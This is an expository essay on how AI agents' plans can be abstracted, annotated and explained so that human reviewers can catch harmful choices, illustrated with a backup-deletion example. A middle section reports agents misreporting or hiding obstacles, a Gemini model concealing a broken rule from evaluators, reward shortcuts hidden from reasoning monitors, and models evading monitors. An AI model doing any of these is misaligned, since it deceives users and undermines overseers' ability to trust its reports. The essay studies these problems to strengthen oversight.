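A plan leaves choices open, so approving it means approving every way of carrying it out. Bäckström and colleagues similarly describe a reactive plan as a compact representation of a set of plans, one for each state from which the agent can reach the goal.

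Suppose the plan in the backup example is to delete enough of the thirty old folders to free 500 GB, and each holds 20 GB. Deleting any 25 or more would do this, so the plan allows 174,437 selections, and 146,596 of them (84%) include the ledger. If the plan also requires every deleted folder to have a copy outside the thirty, and only the ledger lacks one, 27,841 selections remain and none includes the ledger. A reviewer who reads either version will probably picture one selection, but their approval covers every selection that version allows.

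A reviewer can approve all 27,841 selections without inspecting each one, by finding the worst and asking whether the company could accept it. The worst selection loses the accounts in the first version, but only 29 folders that exist elsewhere in the second. If the worst selection is unacceptable, the reviewer can add a condition. Armesto and Kolb prove that a stricter condition never allows a new action, so long as the revision doesn't also give the agent new tools. If the reviewer doesn't add a condition, they have to trust whoever makes the choice, which may be reasonable for the order of the deletions but unreasonable for the definition of "old".

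The count also depends on the agent staying within the plan, and collected trajectories show that agents often don't. If a program blocks any deletion that breaks the conditions, the reviewer is approving 27,841 possible selections. If the conditions exist only as text that the agent reads, the reviewer is approving whatever the agent's permissions allow, including deleting all forty folders.

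## How much detail a plan should show

The plan to delete enough old folders to free 500 GB fits on one line but allows 174,437 different selections of folders. Reading that line is better than reading every selection, as long as it gives the reviewer enough information to judge them all together, which depends on how the planner left out the detail.

An abstract step stands for a set of possible sequences of smaller steps, and refining it means choosing one of them. *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning*, Jason Wolfe's thesis, gives the example of earning a PhD, which may involve millions of actions as small as reading a word or striking a key.

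An abstract step differs from a vague one because anyone can check whether a particular sequence of actions would carry it out. If the step is "free 500 GB from folders more than 90 days old", deleting backup-01 to backup-25 would count, and deleting a folder from last week wouldn't. "Remove the old backups" is vague because the wording doesn't settle which actions count, but it becomes an abstract step once somebody defines "old" and "remove".

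*Sound Abstraction of Probabilistic Actions in The Constraint Mass Assignment Framework* (2013) gives a strict standard for leaving detail out. The forecast from an abstract plan is a range of possible outcomes, which must include the outcome of every concrete version of the plan. A forecast for "free 500 GB" would not meet this standard if it left out the possible loss of ledger-2019.

### Whether a short plan can be carried out

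ABSTRIPS, an early planner, first ignored some preconditions to get a short plan, then added steps to satisfy them. This fails when no steps can satisfy them. Suppose the short plan is to copy the ledger to an archive and delete the original, ignoring how full the archive is. If the archive has no room, the planner has to choose a different short plan, which the reviewer hasn't seen.

Bacchus and Yang (1991) defined this condition in *The Downward Refinement Property*. If a problem with the property has any concrete solution, every abstract solution can be refined into a concrete one without changing the abstract plan. They also found conditions that guarantee the property and that a program can check quickly. But *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) notes that planners can rarely count on the property in actual planning domains.

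Bacchus and Yang (1992), in *The Expected Value of Hierarchical Problem-Solving*, asked what happens when only some abstract plans can be refined. In their model, abstraction speeds up planning a lot if the chance that a plan can be refined is very high or very low, but may not help in between. This is probably because a planner finds most dead ends early when the chance is low, but follows them much further when it is moderate. Reviewers can lose time in a similar way. If half of the outlines they approve turn out to be impossible, they will read about two for every one that the agent carries out.

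Under a sound abstraction, as *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) defines it, a planner can refine each high-level step separately. For example, it could work out how to copy the folders without first working out how to delete the originals.

All these results guarantee only that some refinement works, which is a weakness for a reviewer because that refinement could still be harmful. For example, deleting all thirty folders, including the ledger, is a valid refinement of "free 500 GB".

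### Optimistic and pessimistic descriptions

Bhaskara Marthi, Stuart Russell and Jason Wolfe described an abstract step by the set of states its refinements can reach. They called this approach angelic because it assumes the agent will eventually pick the refinement that suits it best.

The exact set of reachable states is often too large to work with. If an agent can delete or keep each of thirty folders, there are more than a billion possible results. So the planner uses two simpler descriptions. The optimistic one includes every reachable state and perhaps some unreachable ones. The pessimistic one includes only reachable states, but may miss some.

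Suppose there are 30 old folders of 20 GB each. The planner can certainly delete 26 of them, but other programs may have locked the other four. The optimistic description then allows for up to 600 GB of freed space, and the pessimistic one for up to 520 GB.

| Space needed | Within the optimistic description? | Within the pessimistic description? | What the planner can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
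| 500 GB | Yes | Yes | Some refinement works |
| 560 GB | Yes | No | It has to look at the details |
| 700 GB | No | No | No refinement works |

The planner needs the details in only one of the three cases.

A reviewer can't rely on the angelic assumption, because the agent will choose the refinement and doesn't know that the ledger matters. The reviewer needs to know what every refinement would do and what any of them could do. Despite its name, the optimistic description is the one to use for both, because it includes every reachable state. An outcome that appears in all of those states is bound to happen, and an outcome that appears in none of them can't happen. The pessimistic description may omit the loss of the ledger, for example if the ledger is one of the four folders that may be locked.

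### What a step must change and what it may change

This suggests that plans people will review should state, next to each abstract step, what the step must change and what it may change. Planning researchers already compute such lists. In an addendum to their earlier work on summarising hierarchical plans, de Silva, Sardina and Padgham (2017) define a "must literal" as a fact that holds after every successful execution of a step, and a "may" condition as one that holds after at least one successful execution.

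For the backups, the annotated step would be:

```
Remove the old backups
  Must change:  frees some space on the drive
  May change:   destroys any of the 30 old folders,
                including ledger-2019
```

The first line commits the agent to less than the user probably expects. The user needs 500 GB, but the agent could complete this step by deleting a single folder. The second line shows the reviewer the ledger before the agent has chosen anything.

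*Abstract Reasoning for Planning and Coordination* (Clement, Durfee and Barrett, 2007) uses must and may lists to coordinate managers in an imaginary factory, without any of them having to read another's whole plan. The production manager's plan must use up part A, but may or may not occupy machine M1, because M2 can do the same job. The facilities manager, who has to service both machines, can tell from the top-level lists that it is safe to service them before production starts, whatever the production manager chooses. If that wastes too much time, the facilities manager can ask for the lists one level down and look for a way to overlap the work.

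To save computation, the program builds each list from the lists one level below it, so it can label a certainty as a possibility. In the factory example, it marks M2 as something the plan may need, although every way of making the finished part needs it. A "may" label therefore doesn't mean that the plan is unlikely to need the item.

The lists also don't record which changes happen together. "May destroy photos-a" and "may destroy photos-b" each look harmless on their own, but a refinement that deletes both folders loses the photos, so the planner has to add a line for the combination.

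And unless a program holds the agent to the plan, an honest list of possible changes includes all forty folders.

### Which steps to expand

Someone who reads every step in full detail will run out of attention, and someone who reads none will miss the ledger. An ordinary expected-value calculation can help to decide. Expand a step if

chance of a hidden fault × loss × chance that the reviewer would catch it > cost of reading

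Suppose the reviewer's time costs $60 an hour and losing the 2019 accounts would cost the company $50,000. These figures and those below are made up for illustration.

| Detail to read | Chance of a fault | Loss | Chance of catching it | Value of reading | Cost of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the 30 folders to delete | 2% | $50,000 | 50% | $500 | $5 |
| Every file in those folders as well | 2% | $50,000 | 10% more | $100 | $2,400 |
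| Text of the final report | 5% | $20 | 80% | $0.80 | $2 |

The reviewer should read only the thirty names. The list of files contains far more information, but the names already include most of what is useful in it.

Better detail can be worth more than extra detail. If the list of names also showed how many other copies each folder has, the reviewer's chance of catching the fault might rise to 90%, making the list worth $900 to read at almost no extra cost. If software confirms that every folder on the list has a copy, and this cuts the chance of a fault to 1 in 10,000, reading the names is worth only $2.50, so the reviewer can leave the step closed. The chance of catching a fault is the hardest of these figures to guess, and the best evidence on it comes from experiments that compare step lists with summaries.

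The closest match to this rule in the planning literature is Clement and colleagues' "expand-most-threats-first" heuristic, in which the planner first expands the steps with the most potential conflicts into more detail. The heuristic counts conflicts without weighing how serious each would be.

The rule fails when nobody knows the loss. An agent that takes ledger-2019 for an ordinary old backup might put the loss at $100. Reading the names would then be worth $1, and the step would stay closed. To correct the estimate, the agent would need to know that the folder holds the only copy of the accounts, which is the same fact the reviewer needed to find. Errors in the other two factors matter less because a probability can't exceed 1, while a loss has no upper limit.

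With the figures in the table, reading the names is worth the $5 if the loss could exceed $500, which is $5 divided by 2% and again by 50%. So the reviewer only has to decide whether they can rule out a loss that large. They usually can't when the step permanently deletes company files, so they should expand it. They often can if the company can recover deleted folders for a month.

### Fitting the detail to the reader

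The effort of reading a step and the chance of catching a fault both depend on the reader. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) compares this to how a physician explains a diagnosis differently to patients and to colleagues.

In an early test of the idea, *Verbalization* (Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso, 2016) proposed that a robot should turn its record of a journey into language. The accounts varied in specificity (how much detail), locality (which part of the route) and abstraction (whether the robot describes coordinates or corridors and offices). Someone who asks "What happened by the elevator?" needs a detailed answer about one part of the route, while someone who asks "Did you successfully escort Eric?" needs only a single word. A follow-up, *Dynamic generation and refinement of robot verbalization* (Prabhakar et al., 2021), studied how people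 ask for different kinds of account and trained a model to match their wording to a point on these dimensions.

These accounts describe what a robot has already done, but the same choices arise with plans. A reviewer could ask for a one-sentence summary of the whole backup plan and full details of how it would handle one folder.

*I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) offers three fixed levels of detail instead. Alert mode covers only what needs the user's attention, info mode gives a summary without numbers or part names, and debug mode includes everything. The system keeps a history of what it has told the user so it doesn't repeat itself. The paper reports that the narration helped people recover from robot failures faster. For the backups, alert mode would be ideal if it mentioned only the ledger, but someone would first have to decide that a missing second copy deserves an alert.

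When a blind user says "I'm thirsty", the robot guide dog in *From Woofs to Words* (2026) describes a plan rather than only naming the kitchen and the water fountain as destinations. Before moving, it waits for the user to confirm the plan or rephrase the request. While they walk, it describes the surroundings. The user can't glance at a map to fill in what the plan leaves out, so the spoken plan has to include whatever they need to make the decision.

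Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations*, work out what the user is missing. In their example, a rover on Mars plans to recharge at its lander before sampling a rock, and the operator asks why it doesn't go straight to the rock. The system proceeds as follows:

1. It lists the facts the operator might not know, here three battery thresholds and whether the rover's storage is full. Each combination of missing facts is a possible picture of the task in the operator's mind.
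2. It discards the pictures in which the operator's own suggestion would fail, since someone who held one of those wouldn't have suggested it.
3. It looks for the smallest set of facts that would rule out the suggestion in all the remaining pictures.

The operator needs to hear only that sampling requires a battery above 75%, and nothing about storage. Finding the smallest sufficient set of facts is NP-complete, so it can be slow when the list of facts is long, but the method computed explanations efficiently in tests on standard planning problems. Those tests didn't measure whether anyone understood the explanations. The smallest set also may not be the most useful. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) cites a study in which people valued some explanations more than others that the theory treats as equivalent.

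The method assumes that the user's picture is a simplified version of the agent's. This fits the rover, which knows more about its batteries than the operator does. With the backups, though, each side knows something the other doesn't: the agent can look for copies, and the reviewer knows about the accounts. An agent that tailors its plan to what the reviewer seems not to know could leave out the folder names as too technical, even though those names would remind the reviewer of the accounts.

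Many current agent interfaces let the reader choose how much detail to see. Claude Code, for instance, shortens long command output to a few lines that the user can expand. This suits readers of different expertise without anyone having to guess what they know, but readers have to decide whether to open a step from its heading alone. The heading "Remove old backups (30 folders)" gives them no reason to look further, but adding the few words "1 with no other copy" would.

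## Ambiguity, omission and emphasis in plans written in prose

An agent could easily add "1 with no other copy" to a prose plan, but the format doesn't require it to. Most agents still write their plans in prose. Anyone who can approve a plan can read prose, it suits any task, and nobody has to write a domain file first.

GitLab, which makes software for managing code projects, deliberately chose prose for the plan attached to each task in its system. People and agents write the plan together, and other agents then use it to write and review the code. On 9 April 2026 the designers chose Markdown, ordinary text with light marks for headings and lists, over YAML, a format of named fields that a program can look up. The reason recorded in the design document, *Agent plan (MVC)*, was "simplicity and human readability". A week later they decided against any fixed set of fields.

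To act on the plan, a program would once have needed those fields, but GitLab's agents are language models and can read prose. The drawback is that software can easily detect an empty field but not a missing paragraph.

### Five faults

| Fault | What it is | In the backup plan |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The words have two or more distinct meanings | "Remove them" could mean delete them or move them to cheaper storage |
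| Vagueness | A word has no sharp boundary | "Find the old backups" doesn't settle whether 80 days is old |
| Underspecification | The plan doesn't mention a choice that somebody will have to make | "Remove them" doesn't cover a folder that a colleague has open |
| Omission | The plan leaves out a fact that matters to the decision | "Remove them" doesn't mention that ledger-2019 has no other copy |
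| Selective emphasis | The facts are true, but their order or prominence misleads | "This frees 600 GB. All 30 folders are over 90 days old, and 29 have verified copies" |

Removing vagueness from a plan can still leave it ambiguous. "Folders more than 90 days old" gives an exact cutoff, but a folder's age could be counted from its creation or from its last change.

When a plan is underspecified, the choice it leaves out tends to come up during the work. If a colleague has backup-07 open, the agent has to decide what to do, and could stop and ask. But nothing prompts the agent to ask about the fact omitted about ledger-2019, because deleting that folder works exactly like deleting the others.

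In the example of selective emphasis, a reader can work out the fact about the ledger by subtracting 29 from 30. Presenting the same facts in another order would probably lead the reader to a different decision: "One folder, ledger-2019, has no other copy. The other 29 have copies. Deleting all 30 frees 600 GB."

### What reviewers infer from silence

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice explained how people communicate more than their words state. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating, which includes saying as much as the conversation requires, having evidence for it, and staying relevant. They then work out what else must be true if the speaker is cooperating. In one of Grice's examples, a man beside a stranded car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by tells him there is a garage round the corner. The man can infer that, as far as the passer-by knows,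 the garage may be open and have petrol, since the remark would not help otherwise. Grice called what a speaker conveys in this way an implicature.

Someone reviewing a list of thirty folders to delete can reason in the same way:

1. The plan mentions no problem with any of the folders.
2. If one of them held the only copy of something, a cooperative planner who knew this would mention it.
3. The planner is cooperative and knows about the folders.
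4. So none of them holds the only copy of anything.

The conclusion is false although the plan contains no false statement. The mistake is in line 3, which assumes that the agent both knew about the ledger and was cooperating. An agent that knew and kept quiet wasn't cooperating, while an agent that never compared the folders was cooperating but didn't know. The reviewer ends up with the same false belief either way.

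Grice distinguished breaking these expectations openly from breaking them quietly. In his example of an open break, a teacher writes a reference for a philosophy job that praises only the student's English and attendance. Readers know the teacher could have said more, so they infer that the student is weak at philosophy. A speaker who breaks an expectation quietly is, in Grice's words, "liable to mislead". The reviewer of an agent's plan doesn't know what else the agent could have written, so they take an omission to mean there was nothing bad to report.

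Extra detail can make this worse. The three-line plan is so short that a reviewer can't infer much from what it leaves out. A plan that discusses folder dates, running time and cost but not copies gives the reviewer more reason to think that somebody looked into copies and found nothing wrong.

A speaker can also cancel an implicature by adding a few words. If the agent wrote "I haven't checked whether these folders have other copies", the reviewer would stop at line 3. The agent could write this without knowing anything about the ledger.

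### Why omissions are hard to catch

A reviewer can check a false statement in a plan, such as "every old folder has another copy", and can ask what an ambiguous word such as "remove" means. If the plan leaves something out, the reviewer has to think of the question without a prompt from the text. The same plan might not mention who owns the folders, what make the disks are or whether a court has asked for any of the files. Most of these omissions are harmless, but the reviewer can't tell from the plan which one isn't.

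An experienced reviewer may know which question to ask. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this from a survey of 73 experienced users of AI agents. Each participant read short scenarios showing five of 23 kinds of failure and rated how serious and how noticeable each one was. People who had encountered a kind of failure rated it easier to notice than did people who only thought it plausible. But the failures that participants rated most serious were also the ones they rated hardest to notice. The survey collected opinions and did not test whether participants would have caught the failures.

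Sometimes experience can't help at all, as with the EffectMatch cases whose side effects left no sign before execution.

### What users report

Mittal and colleagues drew their list of failures from 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model, GPT-5.1, picked out 4,367 posts that described an agent handling a task in a way its user didn't expect, and sorted the 6,623 failures in them into 23 categories. The table lists the categories most relevant to plans and reports.

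| What the agent did | Share of failures | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Departed from the approved plan | 11.5% | Whether the plan came true |
| Reported actions it never took | 10.3% | The report afterwards |
| Took a serious step without asking | 4.2% | The lack of any approval |
| Misstated what exists, or its condition | 3.2% | Could be either a plan or a report |
| Planned work the user never asked for | 1.8% | The content of the plan |
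| Kept to a plan that events had overtaken | 0.5% | Whether the plan was still right |

In a typical false report, an agent told its user that it had updated 15 files, and the user later found that it hadn't updated one of them. A typical complaint about a plan's content came from a user whose agent kept proposing components the project didn't need, such as a second email service. That user spent a long time reviewing the plan, but could see the unwanted service in it and object.

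The low figure for faulty plans is therefore weak evidence that plans are sound. A user whose plan left out a fact would complain only after discovering the damage and tracing it to the plan, and the taxonomy has no separate category for such complaints. The shares also don't measure how often failures happen. The ranking of failures on Reddit barely correlated with how many survey participants had experienced each one (0.03, where 1 is a perfect match).

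The posts also don't show why an agent went wrong. The user with 15 files knows the report was false, but not whether the agent lost track of a file or hid the gap.

### What the developers' own tests found

OpenAI's two newest models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, according to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. In the backup example, this would be like an agent reporting only that it had archived the old backups when it couldn't copy one folder to the archive.

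This finding concerns what agents disclose after attempting work, not their plans. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) puts it under the heading "Blocker Deception", but a model that hides an obstacle and one that leaves it out as unimportant would produce the same report. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. That fits carelessness better than determined concealment, though a model inclined to hide obstacles might also disclose them when told to.

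Google's evidence concerns the reasoning that a model writes on the way to an answer. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run that penalised a model for taking shortcuts, meaning ways of scoring well without doing the task properly. By accident, the penalty also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

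- Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs in the solutions reflect the number of shortcuts, the model was taking about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts by the end as at the start. The penalty on the reasoning probably caused this, because in a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalised run was small and wasn't part of any released model. Dragan and Popa cite it as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

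Training could affect plans in the same way. Suppose a company rewards an agent whenever a reviewer approves its plan, and reviewers tend to reject plans that mention risks. Training will then favour plans that leave risks out, even if neither the company nor the agent meant to mislead anyone. Developers can't avoid this just by hiding the plan from whoever gives the reward, as they might with private reasoning, because the plan is written to win approval.

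### Carelessness and intent

To tell a careless omission from a deliberate one, an investigator needs to know whether the agent had the fact and whether it left the fact out because of how the reader would react. The trajectory often shows whether it had the fact. If the agent ran a comparison that listed no copies of ledger-2019 and then wrote a plan that didn't mention this, it had the information when it wrote the plan. Motive is harder to establish. An investigator can test for it by running the same task with and without signs that somebody will check the work, since simple forgetfulness shouldn't depend on whether anyone is checking.

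The most direct evidence of intent comes from models that write about concealment. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent taken from an official tutorial by Google and Kaggle, with nobody attacking it. When a tool returned something unexpected, Gemini 3 recognised in its reasoning that an explicit rule applied and that it could comply by refusing. It broke the rule anyway and hid this from the user, and its reasoning discussed the concealment and what evaluators could observe.

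Flaws in that agent's instructions partly excuse the broken rule, but not the concealment. The model was instructed to use a tool to generate Python code, and in one version of the test the tool returned code instead of a number, which arguably fit the instructions. The instructions were also unclear about when to stop and tell the user. The concealment was in the agent's answer to the user, so this too is evidence about reports rather than plans.

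Other findings concern what models leave out, or could leave out, and reveal less about motive. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers slipped hints about the answer into questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so length doesn't indicate completeness. Both models are now old, but there is related evidence from later ones. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra was better in some tests at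 evading monitors that read its reasoning.

There is good evidence that current systems leave out things that matter, and some evidence that a model can do so knowingly. Almost all of this evidence comes from models' reasoning and reports rather than their plans. An experiment on plans would be easy to run. Researchers could put a note in the drive saying that ledger-2019 is the only copy, confirm from the trajectory that the agent read the note, and measure how often its plan mentions that fact.

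### Testing the remedies

**Templates with required fields.** GitLab's agents follow a template if the project has set one. If the template included the line "Folders with no other copy:", the planner would either leave a visible blank or give an answer that somebody can check. Fixing the order of the fields also stops the planner from choosing what to put first, which prevents some selective emphasis.

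OpenAI's measurement comes closest, because the instructions added in Codex work much like a required field for obstacles. But those models had already run into the obstacles they could disclose. An agent that had never compared the folders could write "none known", which would be true but misleading. A better field would also require the agent to say how it checked.

Simplified Technical English, a controlled language that the aerospace industry uses for maintenance manuals, limits writers to approved words with approved meanings. "Follow", for example, means "come after", so writers have to use "obey" for instructions. A company could similarly rule that "remove" always means "delete permanently" and that every age needs a number and a starting date. Those rules would fix the ambiguity and vagueness in the backup plan, but the plan would still delete the ledger.

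**Clarifying questions.** Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (*Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, 2025) removed details from bug reports and let coding agents question a simulated user who had the full reports. The agents fixed more bugs when they could ask questions, but they were poor at telling which reports were missing details. The Reddit posts suggest that agents still err on the side of not asking. In the taxonomy, 4.2% of the failures were serious steps taken without permission, and 1.2% were needless questions.

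Questions work well for ambiguity and underspecification, where the agent can see that it faces a choice. They can also draw out facts that only the reviewer has. An agent that asked "Does the company have to keep any records from before this year?" might learn about the 2019 accounts and look for them. It could ask this without knowing about the ledger, as long as it knew that companies generally keep records.

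Restating a plan can reveal a misunderstanding, but it matters who does it. Pilots repeat a controller's clearance over the radio so that the controller can catch a mishearing. Similarly, if the reviewer writes, "So you'll move these to the archive, and we can still open them there?", the agent learns that the reviewer has misread "remove". If the agent paraphrases its own plan, it may replace "remove" with "delete", which helps, but it can't add a fact it never had. Restating can also lose information, as happened with some of the English plans that GPT-5 turned into formal models.

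A second reader who sees only the plan has the same text to work from as the first, like the judge that Oota and colleagues tested. Access to the facts makes a large difference. In the Caper experiments, the judge made far fewer needless blocks when it had a command's actual results than when it had only predictions.

The second reader should also gather its facts before it reads the planner's explanation, since the fresh instances of Mythos 5 judged the evidence better than the original did. For the backups, the program that compares folders could attach its result to the request for approval, regardless of how the agent worded the plan. If it also had the company's record-keeping rules, it could flag that the accounts have to be kept.

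## Explaining why this plan and not another

A reviewer who knows what an agent will do may still want a reason for it. Suppose the agent now plans to copy ledger-2019 to an archive on another disk and then delete all thirty old folders. The reviewer could ask three questions about this plan:

1. What will you do? A list of the 31 steps is enough of an answer.
2. Why this plan? The agent can reply that it clears the old folders without losing the accounts.
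3. Why this rather than that? For example, why copy the ledger first rather than just delete it? The answer has to compare the plan with the reviewer's alternative.

People who ask why something was done often don't state the alternative they have in mind. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, retell the story of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who explained that he robbed banks because "that's where the money is". This explains why he robbed banks rather than something else, but not why he robbed at all.

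The same researchers showed 15 people plans in three settings and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 were "why" questions and 151 compared the plan with some alternative. The most common type, with 75 questions, was why the plan included a particular action at all, which is what the reviewer wants to know about the copying.

These people already knew the rules of the simulated worlds. Krarup and colleagues also cite a study of people assessing an agent that played the computer game StarCraft, where over 70% of the questions were "what" questions, mostly about things hidden from view. Someone reviewing a clean-up of a large drive probably falls somewhere between these two groups, so answering their "why" question may require giving them a fact they don't have.

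### An explanation as a correction

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats a puzzling plan as a sign that the agent and the reviewer believe different things. The method needs two models of the task, both written in the planning language PDDL. The agent plans with one, and the other is an estimate of what the reviewer believes. An explanation is a set of corrections to the reviewer's model, all taken from the agent's model. The method looks for the smallest set that makes the agent's plan optimal in the corrected model, meaning that no other plan is better.

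Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, and let C\*(M) be the lowest cost of any plan in that model. An explanation is complete if C(π, M′) = C\*(M′), where M′ is the reviewer's model after the corrections.

For the backups, suppose every step costs 1, the goal is to delete all thirty folders, and the AI system and the reviewer both know that a folder needs another copy before it can be deleted. The reviewer wrongly believes that the ledger already has another copy.

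| Model | Cost of the agent's plan | Cost of the cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's | 31 | 31 |
| The reviewer's, before the explanation | 31 | 30 |
| The reviewer's, after the explanation | 31 | 31 |

The explanation only needs to state that ledger-2019 has no other copy. With that correction, the reviewer can see that thirty deletions alone would break the rule. A reviewer who also didn't know the rule would need both the fact and the rule, or they would still expect thirty steps to be enough.

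Chakraborti and colleagues want explanations to be concise as well as complete, because a long list of corrections is hard to absorb. They also call an explanation monotonic if no further correction from the agent's model can make the plan look wrong again.

Their example of an explanation without this property involves a robot called Fetch, which must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives. Its "tuck" action does both. For a user who knows neither requirement and thinks tucking is unnecessary, the single correction "moving requires a tucked arm" is a complete explanation. But suppose the user later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, without learning that tucking lowers it. They will then expect a separate crouching step and be puzzled by the plan again. The monotonic explanation consists of two corrections, that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking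 lowers it.

Listing every difference between the models is always complete and monotonic, but it can be very long. Listing only the differences about actions in the plan can leave out the difference that explains the plan. In the backup example, that list would be empty, because the two models agree about what copying and deleting do and differ only about what is on the drive.

### Finding the smallest explanation

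A program can search for the shortest complete explanation:

1. Start from the reviewer's model.
2. Find the cheapest plan in it. If the agent's plan is as cheap, stop and report the corrections made so far.
3. Otherwise, make one more correction, trying every smaller set of corrections before any larger one, and return to step 2.

Ten differences between the models give 1,024 possible sets of corrections, and the program has to solve a planning problem for each set it tests. To save time, it first tries corrections that concern actions in the agent's plan or in the plan the reviewer would expect. On block-stacking problems with three differences, the search took between 2 and 19 seconds. With ten differences, it took 48 seconds on the easiest problem and nearly two hours on the hardest.

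The search for the shortest monotonic explanation starts instead from the agent's model and looks for the largest set of differences between the agent's and reviewer's models that it can safely leave uncorrected. If leaving some set uncorrected makes the plan look wrong, the program can skip every larger set that contains it.

The explanations were often short. When the models differed in ten ways, the shortest complete explanations had two or three corrections for stacking blocks and one or two for a planetary rover. In a delivery domain with five differences, they had four or five. A faster version, which used simpler tests instead of searching for an optimal plan, usually found explanations of the same length, but on two delivery problems it returned three corrections when a complete explanation needed five.

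### Planning the alternative

Krarup and colleagues don't try to estimate what the reviewer believes. Their software lets the reviewer suggest an alternative and works out what would follow from it:

1. The user asks a question such as "Why doesn't the plan include this action?"
2. The software turns the question into a constraint, here that the plan must include the action, and adds it to the planning files.
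3. The original planner solves the constrained problem.
4. The validator VAL checks the new plan against the original files.
5. The user sees both plans side by side, with their costs, and can add another constraint.

They call this model restriction, because a constraint rules plans out and never allows new ones. In their main example, two robots called Tom and Jerry put away pallets in a warehouse, and the plan takes 20.0 minutes. Early on, Tom passes a pallet without picking it up, and a user might ask why. The software adds the fact "Tom has loaded this pallet" to the goal, and only the loading action can make that fact true. The new plan takes 23.5 minutes, so the user's idea would add three and a half minutes.

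A planner can also meet a constraint in a pointless way. When asked why Tom doesn't prepare shelf 4, the planner produced a 23.0-minute plan in which he prepared it and then carried on much as before. When the researchers required the action to contribute to the goal, the planner produced a 29.0-minute plan in which Tom put a pallet down on shelf 4 and picked it up again. Neither plan shows the user whether there was a sensible use for the shelf.

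For the backups, the agent's plan has 31 steps, and these are the shortest plans under three constraints:

| Goal | The reviewer's question | Constraint | Shortest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all 30 folders | Why copy the ledger to the archive rather than to an external disk? | Use the external disk | 33 steps, because the agent must also connect and eject the disk |
| Delete all 30 folders | Why copy the ledger rather than not? | Don't copy the ledger | None |
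| Free 500 GB | Why copy the ledger rather than not? | Don't copy the ledger | 25 steps, and the ledger stays on the drive |

If the user only needed 500 GB, the question shows that the plan was poor, since the agent had no reason to touch the ledger. Krarup and colleagues found the same effect in tests with randomly generated questions. On the harder problems, many constrained plans were better than the originals because the constraint steered the planner away from poor options. For 86 of the 840 questions, the planner found no plan in the time allowed. The extra planning time for a typical question was under four seconds.

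When a planner returns nothing, the reviewer can't tell whether no plan exists or the planner failed to find one. This is a particular problem for hybrid systems, in which some quantities change continuously, such as a car's speed or the water level in a tank. No procedure can decide in general whether a planning problem of this kind has a solution. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, extends both methods to such systems. To answer questions about alternatives, Sarwar's software builds a constrained model and plans again, and it can try to prove that no plan exists within set limits.

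For problems without a solution, Sarwar adapts model reconciliation to explain the failure. The software looks for an irreducible infeasible set, a group of constraints that can't all hold together, although they could if any one of them were missing. For the backups, such a set would be:

- The ledger must go.
- A folder needs another copy before deletion.
- The ledger has no other copy.
- The agent may not make one.

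A reviewer who gets this list instead of "no plan found" can see which four things to reconsider.

### Trying the methods on people

In a 2018 follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated robot searching a damaged building. The robot knew where rubble had blocked the corridors, but its human commander had only the old map.

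In the first experiment, 22 people played the robot. Each explained 12 routes by marking changes on the commander's map. Those told to use as little information as possible mostly gave the shortest complete explanation, and the others mostly marked every difference from the robot's map. More participants thought map changes were necessary than thought they were sufficient, and many added written comments. Some compared the route's cost with that of a particular alternative.

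In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander and judged whether each of 12 routes was the best available. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for an explanation. The researchers report that people who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly reached the right conclusion. They also mostly recognised when an explanation showed that a route was possible but not that it was the best. About a third of the time, people asked for an explanation even when the route was already the best one on their own map.

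This is good evidence that people can understand map corrections, but weaker evidence that explanations protect them from bad plans. The researchers threatened a 400-point penalty for accepting an impossible route, but every route was possible and every correction was true. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether a commander would notice an impossible route or a false correction.

Krarup and colleagues tested their software on 20 volunteers, who explored the warehouse plan until they felt they understood it. Ten saw the two plans with the differences and costs highlighted, while the other ten saw the same kind of alternative plans without highlighting. The median rating for satisfaction with the explanations, on a five-point scale, was 4 with highlighting and 3 without, a statistically significant difference. The group with highlighting also asked more questions, an average of 5.1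 compared with 3.7.

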